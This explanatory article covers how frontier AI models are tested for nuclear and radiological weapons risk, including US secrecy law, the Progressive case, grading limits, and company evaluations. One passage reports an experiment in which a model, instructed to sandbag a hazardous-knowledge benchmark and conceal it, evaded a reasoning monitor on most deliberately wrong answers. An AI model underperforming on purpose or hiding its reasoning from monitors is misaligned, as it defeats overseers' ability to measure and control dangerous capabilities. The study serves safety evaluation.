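# Testing frontier AI models for nuclear and radiological risk with classified government expertise

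## Why nuclear weapons knowledge is judged inside governments

Nuclear and radiological testing of AI models checks whether a general-purpose AI system could help someone make, steal or use a nuclear weapon or a radiological weapon (a device that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). AI companies do some of this testing themselves, but they cannot do all of it because much of the knowledge that goes into a nuclear weapon is secret by law. A company that is not allowed to see this information cannot easily tell whether its model contains any of it. In the United States, this leaves a large role for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the nuclear arsenal and works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting since 2024.

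The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model can explain a textbook, search the web, write software and work through a long technical problem. Its developer often does not know in advance how good it will be at a particular subject, so testers run dangerous-capability tests around the time of a release. They give the model questions and tasks from a harmful field and record how far it gets. Part of the work is red teaming, which means trying to make the model produce harmful output.

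Testers want to estimate uplift, the extra ability a model gives a malicious person beyond what other available sources give. A model that recites an encyclopedia article on plutonium provides almost none, even if the transcript looks alarming, while one that saves a weapons program a year of failed experiments provides a great deal. Testers therefore need to know what the model supplied and what the person could have found without it. For nuclear weapons, they also need to know whether the model's information is true.

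Most of the Americans who could answer that question work, or once worked, at three laboratories that contractors run for the NNSA. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the other parts of the weapons. The NNSA's scientists use AI as well as judge it. On *AI*, an undated Department of Energy web page, officials describe models that speed up simulations of the stockpile, and they hope AI will cut the time it takes to field a new weapon.

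### Restricted Data

American nuclear secrecy began during World War II and has continued since. Many leading academic scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, so peacetime control of research seemed less strange to them than it would have before the war, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject. Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The 1954 version, with amendments, is still the law.

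The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium); or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified. Under the U.S. Code, "design" includes drawings, specifications and the research data behind them, and "atomic weapon" includes prototypes and test devices, but not a missile that only carries the bomb. The definition covers radiological weapons much less clearly, since someone could build one with a radioactive source from a hospital or industrial site.

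Most secret government information starts out unclassified, and an official has to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Restricted Data is instead classified from the moment it is created, whether the creator is a government laboratory, a private company or a Princeton undergraduate working alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

DOE's regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), is a little less absolute, at least as it stood in July 2026. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification decides on it. But if a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department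 must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made such a decision, though not what the decision was about.

It is unclear how these provisions fit together. If a private researcher works something out months before the Secretary signs a document classifying it, the information is probably secret in the meantime because of the presumption. But a presumption that awaits the Secretary's signature is weaker than secrecy at birth, and the only court to address that doctrine directly did so in 1979, long before the present rule.

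Not all nuclear information is secret. To classify something new, the Director has to conclude that its release could reasonably cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Director considers, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists or foreign governments develop a weapon, and whether so many knowledgeable people already know it that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. If significant doubt remains, the information stays open. The regulation also lists what is presumed secret and what is presumed open. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret. Basic physics, chemistry and engineering are presumed open, as is most information about civilian power reactors. For the production of nuclear material, the general description of a process is presumed open, but the details of its critical steps are presumed secret. A student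 and a chatbot could cross that line in one conversation without any warning.

The U.S. Code also requires the Department of Energy (DOE) to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever can be published without undue risk. The Department of Defense must agree before data on the military use of weapons is declassified, and the President settles disputes. DOE reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and members of the public may propose information for declassification. Leaked information stays classified, although a sufficiently authoritative leak will prompt DOE to consider declassifying it. A model trained on public websites may therefore have learned facts that are still legally classified.

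Expertise alone does not entitle a person to see secret nuclear weapons data. Under the U.S. Code, investigators must first report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Department of Energy must then determine that giving the person access will not endanger national defense. Contractors must agree in writing not to give access to anyone who has not been cleared. At the weapons laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* (2025) requires the same investigation for every employee who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present.

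The penalties are heavy and depend mostly on state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had "reason to believe" that the data would serve those ends, the maximum is ten years. Acquiring the data with intent to injure the United States can also bring a life sentence. A milder provision matters more for AI companies that want to hire retired weapons designers. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former government employees, service members and contractors face a fine of up to $12,500 if they knowingly give Restricted Data to someone without authorization, even if they meant no harm. A retired designer who joins an AI company therefore still cannot legally share Restricted Data with colleagues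 who are not authorized to receive it.

### United States v. Progressive

The main court test of these rules against a private publisher was *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case over a magazine article in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The case began with a request for a fact-check.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He interviewed scientists and DOE employees and collected his material in public. On February 27, 1979, the magazine delivered a copy to DOE with a letter from its managing editor, Samuel Day, asking the department to verify the article's technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data, telephoned to ask the magazine not to publish, and offered to help rewrite the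 secret parts. The magazine declined. The government sued on March 8. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

The defendants mainly argued that any diligent seeker could find everything in the piece. The government conceded that this was true of some of it, but its lawyers said the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Warren sided with the government, partly because nothing in the documents before him showed that some of the article's concepts were already public. He also reasoned that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell what mattered, ask the right questions and make the right guesses, so the result was not already public even where the material he used was.

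Warren thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many scientists. But it might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The judge was comparing a weapons program that had the article with one that did not, and asking how much time the article would save. This is very nearly what AI evaluators now call uplift.

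Warren based his decision on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would badly damage free speech, but later courts and legislatures could repair that damage, whereas he thought wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a thermonuclear war. The argument is powerful but slightly worrying, because it favors the censor whenever the feared harm is large enough, almost regardless of how likely that harm is.

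The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the design concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature. Other experts swore the opposite, and Warren remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions." He considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more conflicting opinions. He did offer the parties a panel of mediators that included two senior weapons scientists, and its members would have needed clearances.

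In June the defendants made a stronger argument. Two government reports containing the key ideas had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years because officials had declassified them by mistake, and newspapers and magazines had printed parts of the story. In a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (1979) kept the injunction in place. Warren held that the mistaken declassification had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read them. He dismissed the press articles as speculation, relying on an earlier appeals court decision that distinguished a reporter's guess from confirmation by an official in a position to know.

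The government gave up the case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the length of the ban at six months and nineteen days.

Because the government dropped the suit, no higher court decided whether Warren was right, and his decision does not bind other judges. Warren found that the Act applied, but he added that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without it. It is therefore unclear from the opinion whether the born-secret doctrine alone would justify an injunction if the government could show that information fell within the Act's definition but not that disaster would follow. The case also did not settle whether prosecutors could convict a person who had worked something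 out from public sources, because it concerned only an injunction and nobody went on trial.

### The grading problem

An AI company faces much the same problem Day did when he wrote to DOE. It has a technical text on nuclear weapons and does not know whether the text is correct, and the people who do know are not free to say. Like any exam, a test of the company's model needs questions, a correct answer to each, and a judge who can mark answers that do not match the key word for word.

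Even writing the test questions is a problem. An outsider can write one on anything in a university physics library, but does not know which steps have actually held up weapons programs, and those are the steps worth asking about. A list of them from somebody who does know would be revealing even without the answers. To prevent this sort of leak, DOE lets its cleared employees collect public articles on nuclear weapons but forbids them to put together a collection of only the articles that contain classified information, because the selection would reveal which information is classified.

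For some steps the correct answer is itself Restricted Data, so an unclassified answer key can't include it. The remaining question is whether a cleared physicist could instead read the model's answer and confirm that it is correct.

The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) bars people with clearances from commenting on classified information that appears in public sources. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Even a nod or a note in the margin counts. The current Code of Federal Regulations contains the same prohibition and extends it to information that a cleared person merely suspects is Restricted Data. The reasoning follows the distinction Judge Robert Warren relied on in June 1979 in *United States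 v. Progressive*. Many of the claims about nuclear weapons on the internet are wrong, and a foreign weapons program has to spend time and money finding out which are right. If an official confirms a claim, the program no longer has to check it.

If officials answered the harmless questions and said "no comment" to the others, anyone could compile a list of secrets from the questions they declined. In the bulletin, DOE therefore warns its employees against using the phrase selectively and suggests a blanket reply that the department does not comment on this type of information. The same reasoning rules out some compromises in AI testing. A cleared grader who marked an AI company's easy questions and returned the sensitive ones blank would reveal which ones were sensitive, while a grader who marked all of them would confirm or deny the accuracy of each answer.

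Under exceptions to the policy, the department can discuss such material where safety or public health requires it, and it may tell people who submit documents for classification review what the result was. That result would not give a company what it needs, because a ruling that a passage is classified does not confirm that the passage is correct, though it comes uncomfortably close to doing so. The *Progressive* litigation shows how hard the two are to separate. To stop the article, the government had to argue that it was correct, and Warren described it in his published opinion as accurate, detailed and comprehensive.

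Suppose an evaluator at an AI company, who has a doctorate in physics but no security clearance, asks a model about a step in weapons development and gets a fluent answer containing a specific number. The number may be wrong, correct and already published, or correct and secret, because the model either picked it up from a leak or worked it out. Finding the number in the open literature offers some reassurance, although the literature may also be wrong and no official will confirm it. The evaluator learns very little from not finding it, since the number could be either invented or secret. Another physicist can check that the answer is physically possible, but so are many useless designs. A second model might agree with the first because both were trained on the same mistaken web page. A former weapons designer at the company, if there is one, is not allowed to discuss the answer.

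Suppose a model confidently answers all 20 questions on a test, but public sources can confirm or refute only 12 of its answers. The model got 11 of those right. The other 8 can't be graded, so the true score could be anywhere from 11 to 19 out of 20, or 55 to 95 percent. If the company has decided to add safeguards at 80 percent, it can't tell whether the model has reached that threshold. Adding more questions of the same kind will not narrow the range.

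The 8 open questions are also a biased sample. Uplift is what a model adds to other available sources, so a model adds least, almost by definition, on questions that public sources can settle. It can still add something. Morland's article worried the government because it correctly combined scattered public information, and a model can do that for anyone who asks. An uncleared tester could measure how much time this help saves, but someone with a clearance would have to judge whether the result would work.

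If a company mistakes a model's confident nonsense for a dangerous secret, it will block legitimate physics and may hold back the model for no reason. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will release a real secret. A wrong answer could even do some good by sending a would-be bomb-maker down one of Warren's blind alleys, but no company could responsibly count on that without knowing that the approach would fail.

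### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

If a private person can create Restricted Data without meaning to, a machine may be able to as well. Zhang and Henderson, whose essay is the fullest treatment of this question, think it very likely. The definition covers data regardless of who or what produces it, and *Progressive* suggests that data can qualify even if every ingredient was public. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and write that the government classified his work.

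Zhang and Henderson distinguish between two kinds of release. Some companies keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on their own servers and can filter its outputs. For those models, perhaps only a particular output would be secret. If a company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and nobody can recall the copies. If people can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, they argue, the weights or some part of them may have been born secret during training.

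They also make an argument about intent. The Act's prison terms for disclosure apply only to a person who intends to injure the country or help a foreign one, or who has reason to believe the data will be used that way. In their reading, Warren more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article was harmful. On this view, a company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from advanced models has already supplied some of the evidence against itself. If courts accepted that, the frankest companies would run the greatest legal risk, which would discourage them from speaking openly.

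All of this is argument by analogy from one unreviewed decision, and Zhang and Henderson name no case in which the government has classified a model's output or its weights. DOE's rule requires a Secretary-level decision for private information, which makes it hard to treat every stray paragraph as a secret. An order to keep weights secret would also raise a free-speech question, because it would stop somebody from publishing them. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) calls the law very uncertain, but its discussion of export controls supports the government somewhat. Courts have sometimes protected source code as speech, and Morland's article was plainly speech, but the case for restricting weights may be stronger because weights only tell a computer what to do and no human can read them.

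The same difficulty arises in export law. An analysis in Just Security concludes that frontier models can probably already generate technical information that export rules control, and that a foreign user may need only the public chat window to get it. Congress may settle part of the question for nuclear information through the ATOMIC Act, a July 2026 bill that would count generating restricted data as an "AI nuclear incident", according to KSL NewsRadio.

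If a model correctly answers a company tester's question about a nuclear secret, the test might leave Restricted Data in a log file on an ordinary server, where an employee with no clearance could see it and have no way to recognize it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance so that developers, especially smaller ones, know when to contact it. They also suggest that if an average person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, perhaps governments should put more effort into blocking the later steps toward a weapon and less into guarding the information.

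### Biology and chemistry

Companies also test their models for help with biological and chemical weapons, and those tests are much easier to grade. Biology and chemistry have no Restricted Data. DOE's regulation lists both among the basic sciences presumed to be open, and a university virologist who writes down an alarming discovery does not create a classified document. The experts work in universities, hospitals and drug companies as well as in government. An AI company can hire some of them to write hard questions, have others mark the answers, and pay for a trial in which one group of novices works with the model and another without it. The company may well keep the questions private for safety, but it knows the answers.

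Governments also hold classified information about biological and chemical threats, such as what particular groups have tried to do, and companies cannot see that either. But a tester can still judge a model's laboratory advice without it. In a 1979 brief to Warren's court, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that recombinant DNA could one day "surface means of destruction that ought not be published", but Congress has never created a born-secret regime for biology.

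AI companies seem to have made more progress where they can evaluate their own test results, as one would expect. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report that AI developers have produced valuable advice on preventing AI from helping with biological weapons and are increasingly discussing chemical weapons, while nuclear weapons have received less attention. They suggest that the perceived need for nuclear expertise and classified access may have discouraged work on nuclear risks.

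They also think the obstacle is smaller than it looks. A terrorist group could perhaps build a crude nuclear device from information that is already public, but it would mainly lack the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments keep under guard. On that view, much of the danger depends on whether a model can help someone get past that security, and testers can study much of that without knowing any weapon designs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for the workshops behind the paper, and its members have an obvious interest in the conclusion that they can do this work without clearances. The argument about material is much older than the AI industry, however, though it concerns terrorists. Warren was worried about a medium-sized country with its own reactors and scientists, and what such a government lacks could well be design knowledge, which an uncleared tester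 cannot assess in a model's answers.

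## What developers can test without classified information

An AI company without access to nuclear secrets can still question its model about everything in the open literature. The system card for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards published with it, gives one of the fullest public accounts of such testing. It describes two sets of nuclear questions. OpenAI had used sets of the same size on its o1 model in December 2024. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what AI can do today, but the tests show fairly precisely how much a capable developer can test without classified information.

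### OpenAI's multiple-choice tests

The larger set has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics that matter for nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The topics include reactor physics, radiation detection, uranium enrichment, theft of material, and the design and physics of weapons.

The smaller set has 87 multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge or tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn on the job and seldom write down. Some questions need extra calculations or draw on several fields. Most of the topics concern radiation exposure, radiological weapons, sabotage, and acquiring radioactive sources. Only two, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, directly concern making a nuclear explosive. (OpenAI counts nine topics but lists ten.) Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer on a fellowship at MIT, wrote the questions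 for both sets.

Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, had the best reported score on both sets, with 77 percent on the larger and 74 percent on the smaller. GPT-4.5 did about as well as o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on the larger set. On the smaller set, GPT-4.5 beat the older GPT-4o by 9 percentage points, or about eight questions.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. It cautioned that its testers had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so they could not assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". It added that much of the difficulty of building a weapon is physical. Fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes) is tightly controlled, and the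 plants that make it are expensive and hard to hide.

The company rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as a whole and did not rate nuclear risk separately. The rating seems to have come from biology, where the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

Multiple-choice questions partly solve a company's grading problem. The question writer sets the correct answer in advance, so nobody has to judge a model's free-form answer. But the answer key still cannot include classified information.

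OpenAI's biology tests for the same model were much more thorough. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, helped write long-form questions and detailed marking rubrics, and a biosecurity expert checked the automated grader against them. For a separate test on laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs answered the same questions as the model. Their median score was 42 percent, while GPT-4.5 scored 18 percent. OpenAI's account of the nuclear tests includes no comparable human score, so it is hard to know whether 74 percent is what a good graduate student would get or more than most professionals could manage.

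### Reading the scores

A high score on questions like these is fairly weak evidence of danger. The answers are unclassified, so a model that knows them may add little to what a patient reader could find in a good library. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing it. OpenAI does not say how many options each question has, but if it has four, a model that knew 65 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 74 percent.

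The smaller test is also short, with only 87 questions. If these are a fair sample of the questions Hecla might have written, a score of 74 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, as large as GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. The lead is firmer than this suggests, because both models answered the same questions. A total score can also hide failure on the topic that matters most. Each of the ten topics has about nine questions, so a model that failed every question on improvised nuclear devices and got everything else right would still score around 90 percent.

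A model's accuracy on individual questions can be very different from the chance that a project relying on its advice succeeds. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model's advice is right 74 percent of the time at each step, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project. The project then succeeds about 5 percent of the time. If the advice is right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Real projects are more forgiving, because people notice mistakes and try again. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the last twenty points on a test may matter much more than the first seventy, which is a reason to remain cautious about a model that scores 74 percent.

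A low score would be more reassuring if the model had given its best answers, but often it hasn't. Before OpenAI added safeguards, GPT-4.5 scored 59 percent on one group of long-form biology questions. Afterward it scored zero on every group because it refused to answer. Anyone who could get past the refusals could presumably still get the information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more recent example, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons. Astra got 63 percent as marked, and 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI reports both figures so that readers don't mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong, so its true score is somewhere between the two.

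A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this on a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). When OpenAI told Astra to do badly, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same kind of monitor had caught the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would sandbag unprompted. OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag.

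Even an honest score is only a lower bound, because better prompts, extra tools or further training can bring out abilities that a test missed. The public questions therefore work best as a screen. A model that fails questions on basic reactor physics is unlikely to solve the harder problems that the government keeps secret, so a low score, if honestly obtained, can rule out many of the more advanced abilities. A high score means only that people with access to better information should examine the model. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says of its tests in general that some can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but that a good result on them does not prove that it has. Scores were already in the seventies early in 2025, so the nuclear screen was probably not ruling out much even then.

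### From tracked risk to research category

OpenAI at first tracked CBRN threats as a single category. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, it graded that risk from "low" to "critical".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the category less than seven weeks after the GPT-4.5 card. It kept biological and chemical risk as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a new list of "research categories". For a tracked category, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, measures every major release against them, requires safeguards before releasing a model that crosses one, and publishes the results. For a research category, it promises to keep working on threat models and tests and to share summaries "where feasible".

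OpenAI's framework no longer sets a nuclear threshold and only describes the ability that would cause concern. A model would have that ability if it could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or help someone develop or gain access to a nuclear one, or greatly speed that up, without being detected. The company's "potential response" would be to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

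OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but its explanation seems to point mostly to measurability. It cites the amount of classified expertise that a working weapon requires and the physical barriers, and concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Severity is unlikely to be the problem, since OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones.

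There is a decent case for the decision. A published score that leaves out the hardest steps can falsely reassure people, and a threshold is of little use if the company has no means of checking it. OpenAI also said it would keep training its models not to help with high-risk weapons questions, testing whether they refuse, and consulting national security officials about how to assess the risk.

But the decision oddly means that a severe risk gets less routine measurement because it is harder to measure. The decision also covers radiological weapons, even though secrecy is a much smaller obstacle there. Most of the topics in Hecla's 87 questions were about radiological threats or sabotage. OpenAI puts nuclear risks first because they are more severe, and it defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many radiological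 attacks would presumably fall short of that, which is a reason to give them a lower priority but not to consider them untestable.

OpenAI's later cards follow the new scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, covers biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and its update on research categories is about sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates its three models in the same areas. In September 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for self-improvement, but gave no rating for nuclear risk. OpenAI may well have run nuclear tests on these models without publishing the results, but outsiders can no longer follow the trend. If the company had published Astra's score on the old 222 questions, anyone could have compared it with deep research's 77 percent.

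The law has brought nuclear risk partly back into scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists all four CBRN risks among those the company must manage. Its threshold for harm is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a radiological device contaminated part of a city, cleanup costs alone might reach $1 billion.

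The CBRN scale in OpenAI's framework has three tiers, and the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. A Tier 2 model can help a novice create a known biological or chemical weapon. A Tier 3 model can help an expert invent a new threat, or can carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat by itself. OpenAI repeats its explanation that nuclear weapons work requires a classified setting and promises more research. So the company accepts that it has to manage nuclear risk but has not published a description of a model whose nuclear capabilities would be too dangerous.

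### Amazon's threshold

Amazon included nuclear weapons in its risk threshold but did not describe a test for them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assessed what was then the company's most capable model. A model meets Amazon's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public tools offer, that enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".

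The automated tests behind the verdict covered biology and chemistry. Nova Premier correctly answered 84 percent of 1,273 WMDP biology questions and 66 percent of 408 chemistry questions. It scored 48 percent on a test about errors in published laboratory protocols and 23 percent on a harder, open-ended one. The description of the tests comes closest to nuclear matters when it lists radiochemical separations among WMDP's subjects. WMDP's creators had also removed sensitive information before publishing the benchmark.

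For the human part of the evaluation, the outside firm Nemesys Insights selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three specialists scored each answer blind. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had labeled "Definitely Should Not Respond". Direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model showed an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold on biological threats. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

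There was no nuclear version of this exercise, possibly because specialists without clearances could not have fully graded one. The finding on "CBRN" therefore rests on only two of the four categories. The wording of the threshold makes this gap easy to overlook. Hardly any model could enable a non-expert to "reliably produce" a nuclear weapon through instruction alone, because a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. A model could therefore greatly help a weapons program and still fall below the threshold.

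### Theft and sabotage

In its *Research Update* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum argues that AI companies can avoid the problem of secrecy by studying what comes before weapons development, namely the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities. The Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for nuclear security experts and AI developers during 2025.

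The experts said the most severe outcomes were theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases enough radiation from a facility to do serious harm. An AI company then has to estimate whether a model makes either of these more likely to succeed.

Testers need to know what has stopped thieves and saboteurs so far. Nuclear operators use several independent layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the others, and they put the strongest protection around the most dangerous material. Some layers detect intruders, and others delay them until guards arrive. Operators also try to prevent attacks by restricting information about building layouts, transport schedules and security systems. A language model might weaken this protection by helping an attacker infer much of a floor plan from scattered public documents.

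The Forum describes three abilities that could weaken these defenses. A model might combine public information to find a weak point in a facility. It might help plan an attack and refine the plan by simulating scenarios. Or it might write convincing false messages that deceive staff or help recruit an insider. Nuclear operators have traditionally been open with the public about safety, and the Forum suggests this openness was less risky when people had to request documents and read through them themselves.

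A company could invent a facility with planted weaknesses, write a few hundred realistic public documents about it, and test whether people working with a model find the weaknesses faster than people with only a search engine. Security specialists could score the results, and no real site would be at risk. The Forum lists designing evaluations that need no sensitive or classified information as future work, so there is not yet a body of results.

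This route also depends on some secret information. The Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about security procedures, vulnerabilities and threat scenarios is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. Without it, developers will struggle to design realistic tests, including plausible invented facilities, or decide how much help is too much. The experts hope they can describe credible threats to developers without revealing the details. This seems more feasible for theft and sabotage than for weapon design, where the details are often what matters.

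It is also hard to decide what a model should refuse. In biology, a tester can identify particular knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but planning a break-in at a nuclear site takes skills that would work equally well at a chemical plant or a bank. One of those skills is combining public documents, and a model that could not do this would be useless for ordinary research. The Forum mentions removing some information from models, filtering conversations, and publishing less about nuclear sites, but it is unsure which of these would help and which industry should be responsible.

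### How much knowledge matters

The Frontier Model Forum's approach is based on the argument Lackner and Kara made about terrorists, that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. The Forum therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than focusing on what AI models can do. OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in its GPT-4.5 system card.

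The other steps still matter, however, even when one is a bottleneck. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of building a device that works. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If a model's advice raised the 20 percent to 80, the overall chance would be 1 in 1,250, which is four times as high but still small. For a government with a 50 percent chance of producing the material, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 10 percent to 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people who agree about the bottleneck can disagree about the danger if one is thinking of a terrorist group and the other of a state.

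Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make the strongest case on the other side. They argue that language models may soon replace some of the scarce skilled people a weapons program needs, by guiding less experienced staff through work that used to depend on tacit knowledge. In their worst case, frontier systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

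They also explain why this might happen even though no AI company wants it. Broad ability brings in more customers, so developers have a reason to make general-purpose models good at all of mathematics, programming and science. A model that becomes good at physics and engineering for drug companies and factories also becomes better at the physics and engineering of weapons. Narrow software had no such side effect, because nobody would build a tool for a task without a market.

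They also think models could help a government produce fissile material, which depends partly on knowing how to design, build and run the plants. If they are right, material and knowledge are not separate barriers, and the multiplication above understates the effect because the same model would improve the chances of overcoming both. This does not apply to a terrorist group that has no hope of running an enrichment plant. For such a group, the nearest equivalent would be help with theft, which makes the Forum's workshops relevant again.

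In their account, the production of fissile material is also the main warning sign governments have watched for, because satellites and inspectors can detect large plants and their emissions, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Anything that made production smaller or easier to conceal would weaken this warning as well as the barrier to building a weapon.

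Allison and Herzog put this into a simple model. Their Relative Advantage Index is RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t and D is the world's ability to detect a hidden program. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives an index of −30 and favors detection. P then follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and later leveling off, because commercial technology improves steadily. D rises in jumps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, such as the 1991 discovery of Iraq's large clandestine program. If P doubled twice, to 80, while D jumped once, by 10 to 60, the index would be +20 and hiding a program would look likely to succeed.

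The starting values are judgments on an abstract scale, and the index can't be used to estimate how likely the bad outcome is. Allison and Herzog offer it as a way of organizing the problem, not as a forecast. It does show how quickly a comfortable lead can disappear when one side's progress compounds and the other side advances only after a scandal.

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will be so useful. Allison and Herzog discuss 2025 work by the scholar Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs. Complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions have slowed proliferation before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is so widespread that a government will already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations.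 The analogy is only partly convincing, because a nuclear program can't experiment as freely as a drone pilot, who can crash a cheap machine and try again the same afternoon. Each failed attempt is a serious loss for the program, and every attempt risks exposing it.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls it an unsubstantiated assumption that nuclear capability will emerge in general-purpose models. A good deal of public evidence supports her. Companies train these models largely on public text, from which OpenAI removed a narrow set of weapons-proliferation data before training GPT-4.5. Neither a score of 74 percent on unclassified multiple-choice questions nor an abstract index shows that a model can do a weapon designer's job. But the evidence that would settle the matter is mostly secret, so the lack of public evidence supports her view less than it would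 in another field. A developer can also fairly answer that it has to build safeguards before a capability appears, because afterward is too late.

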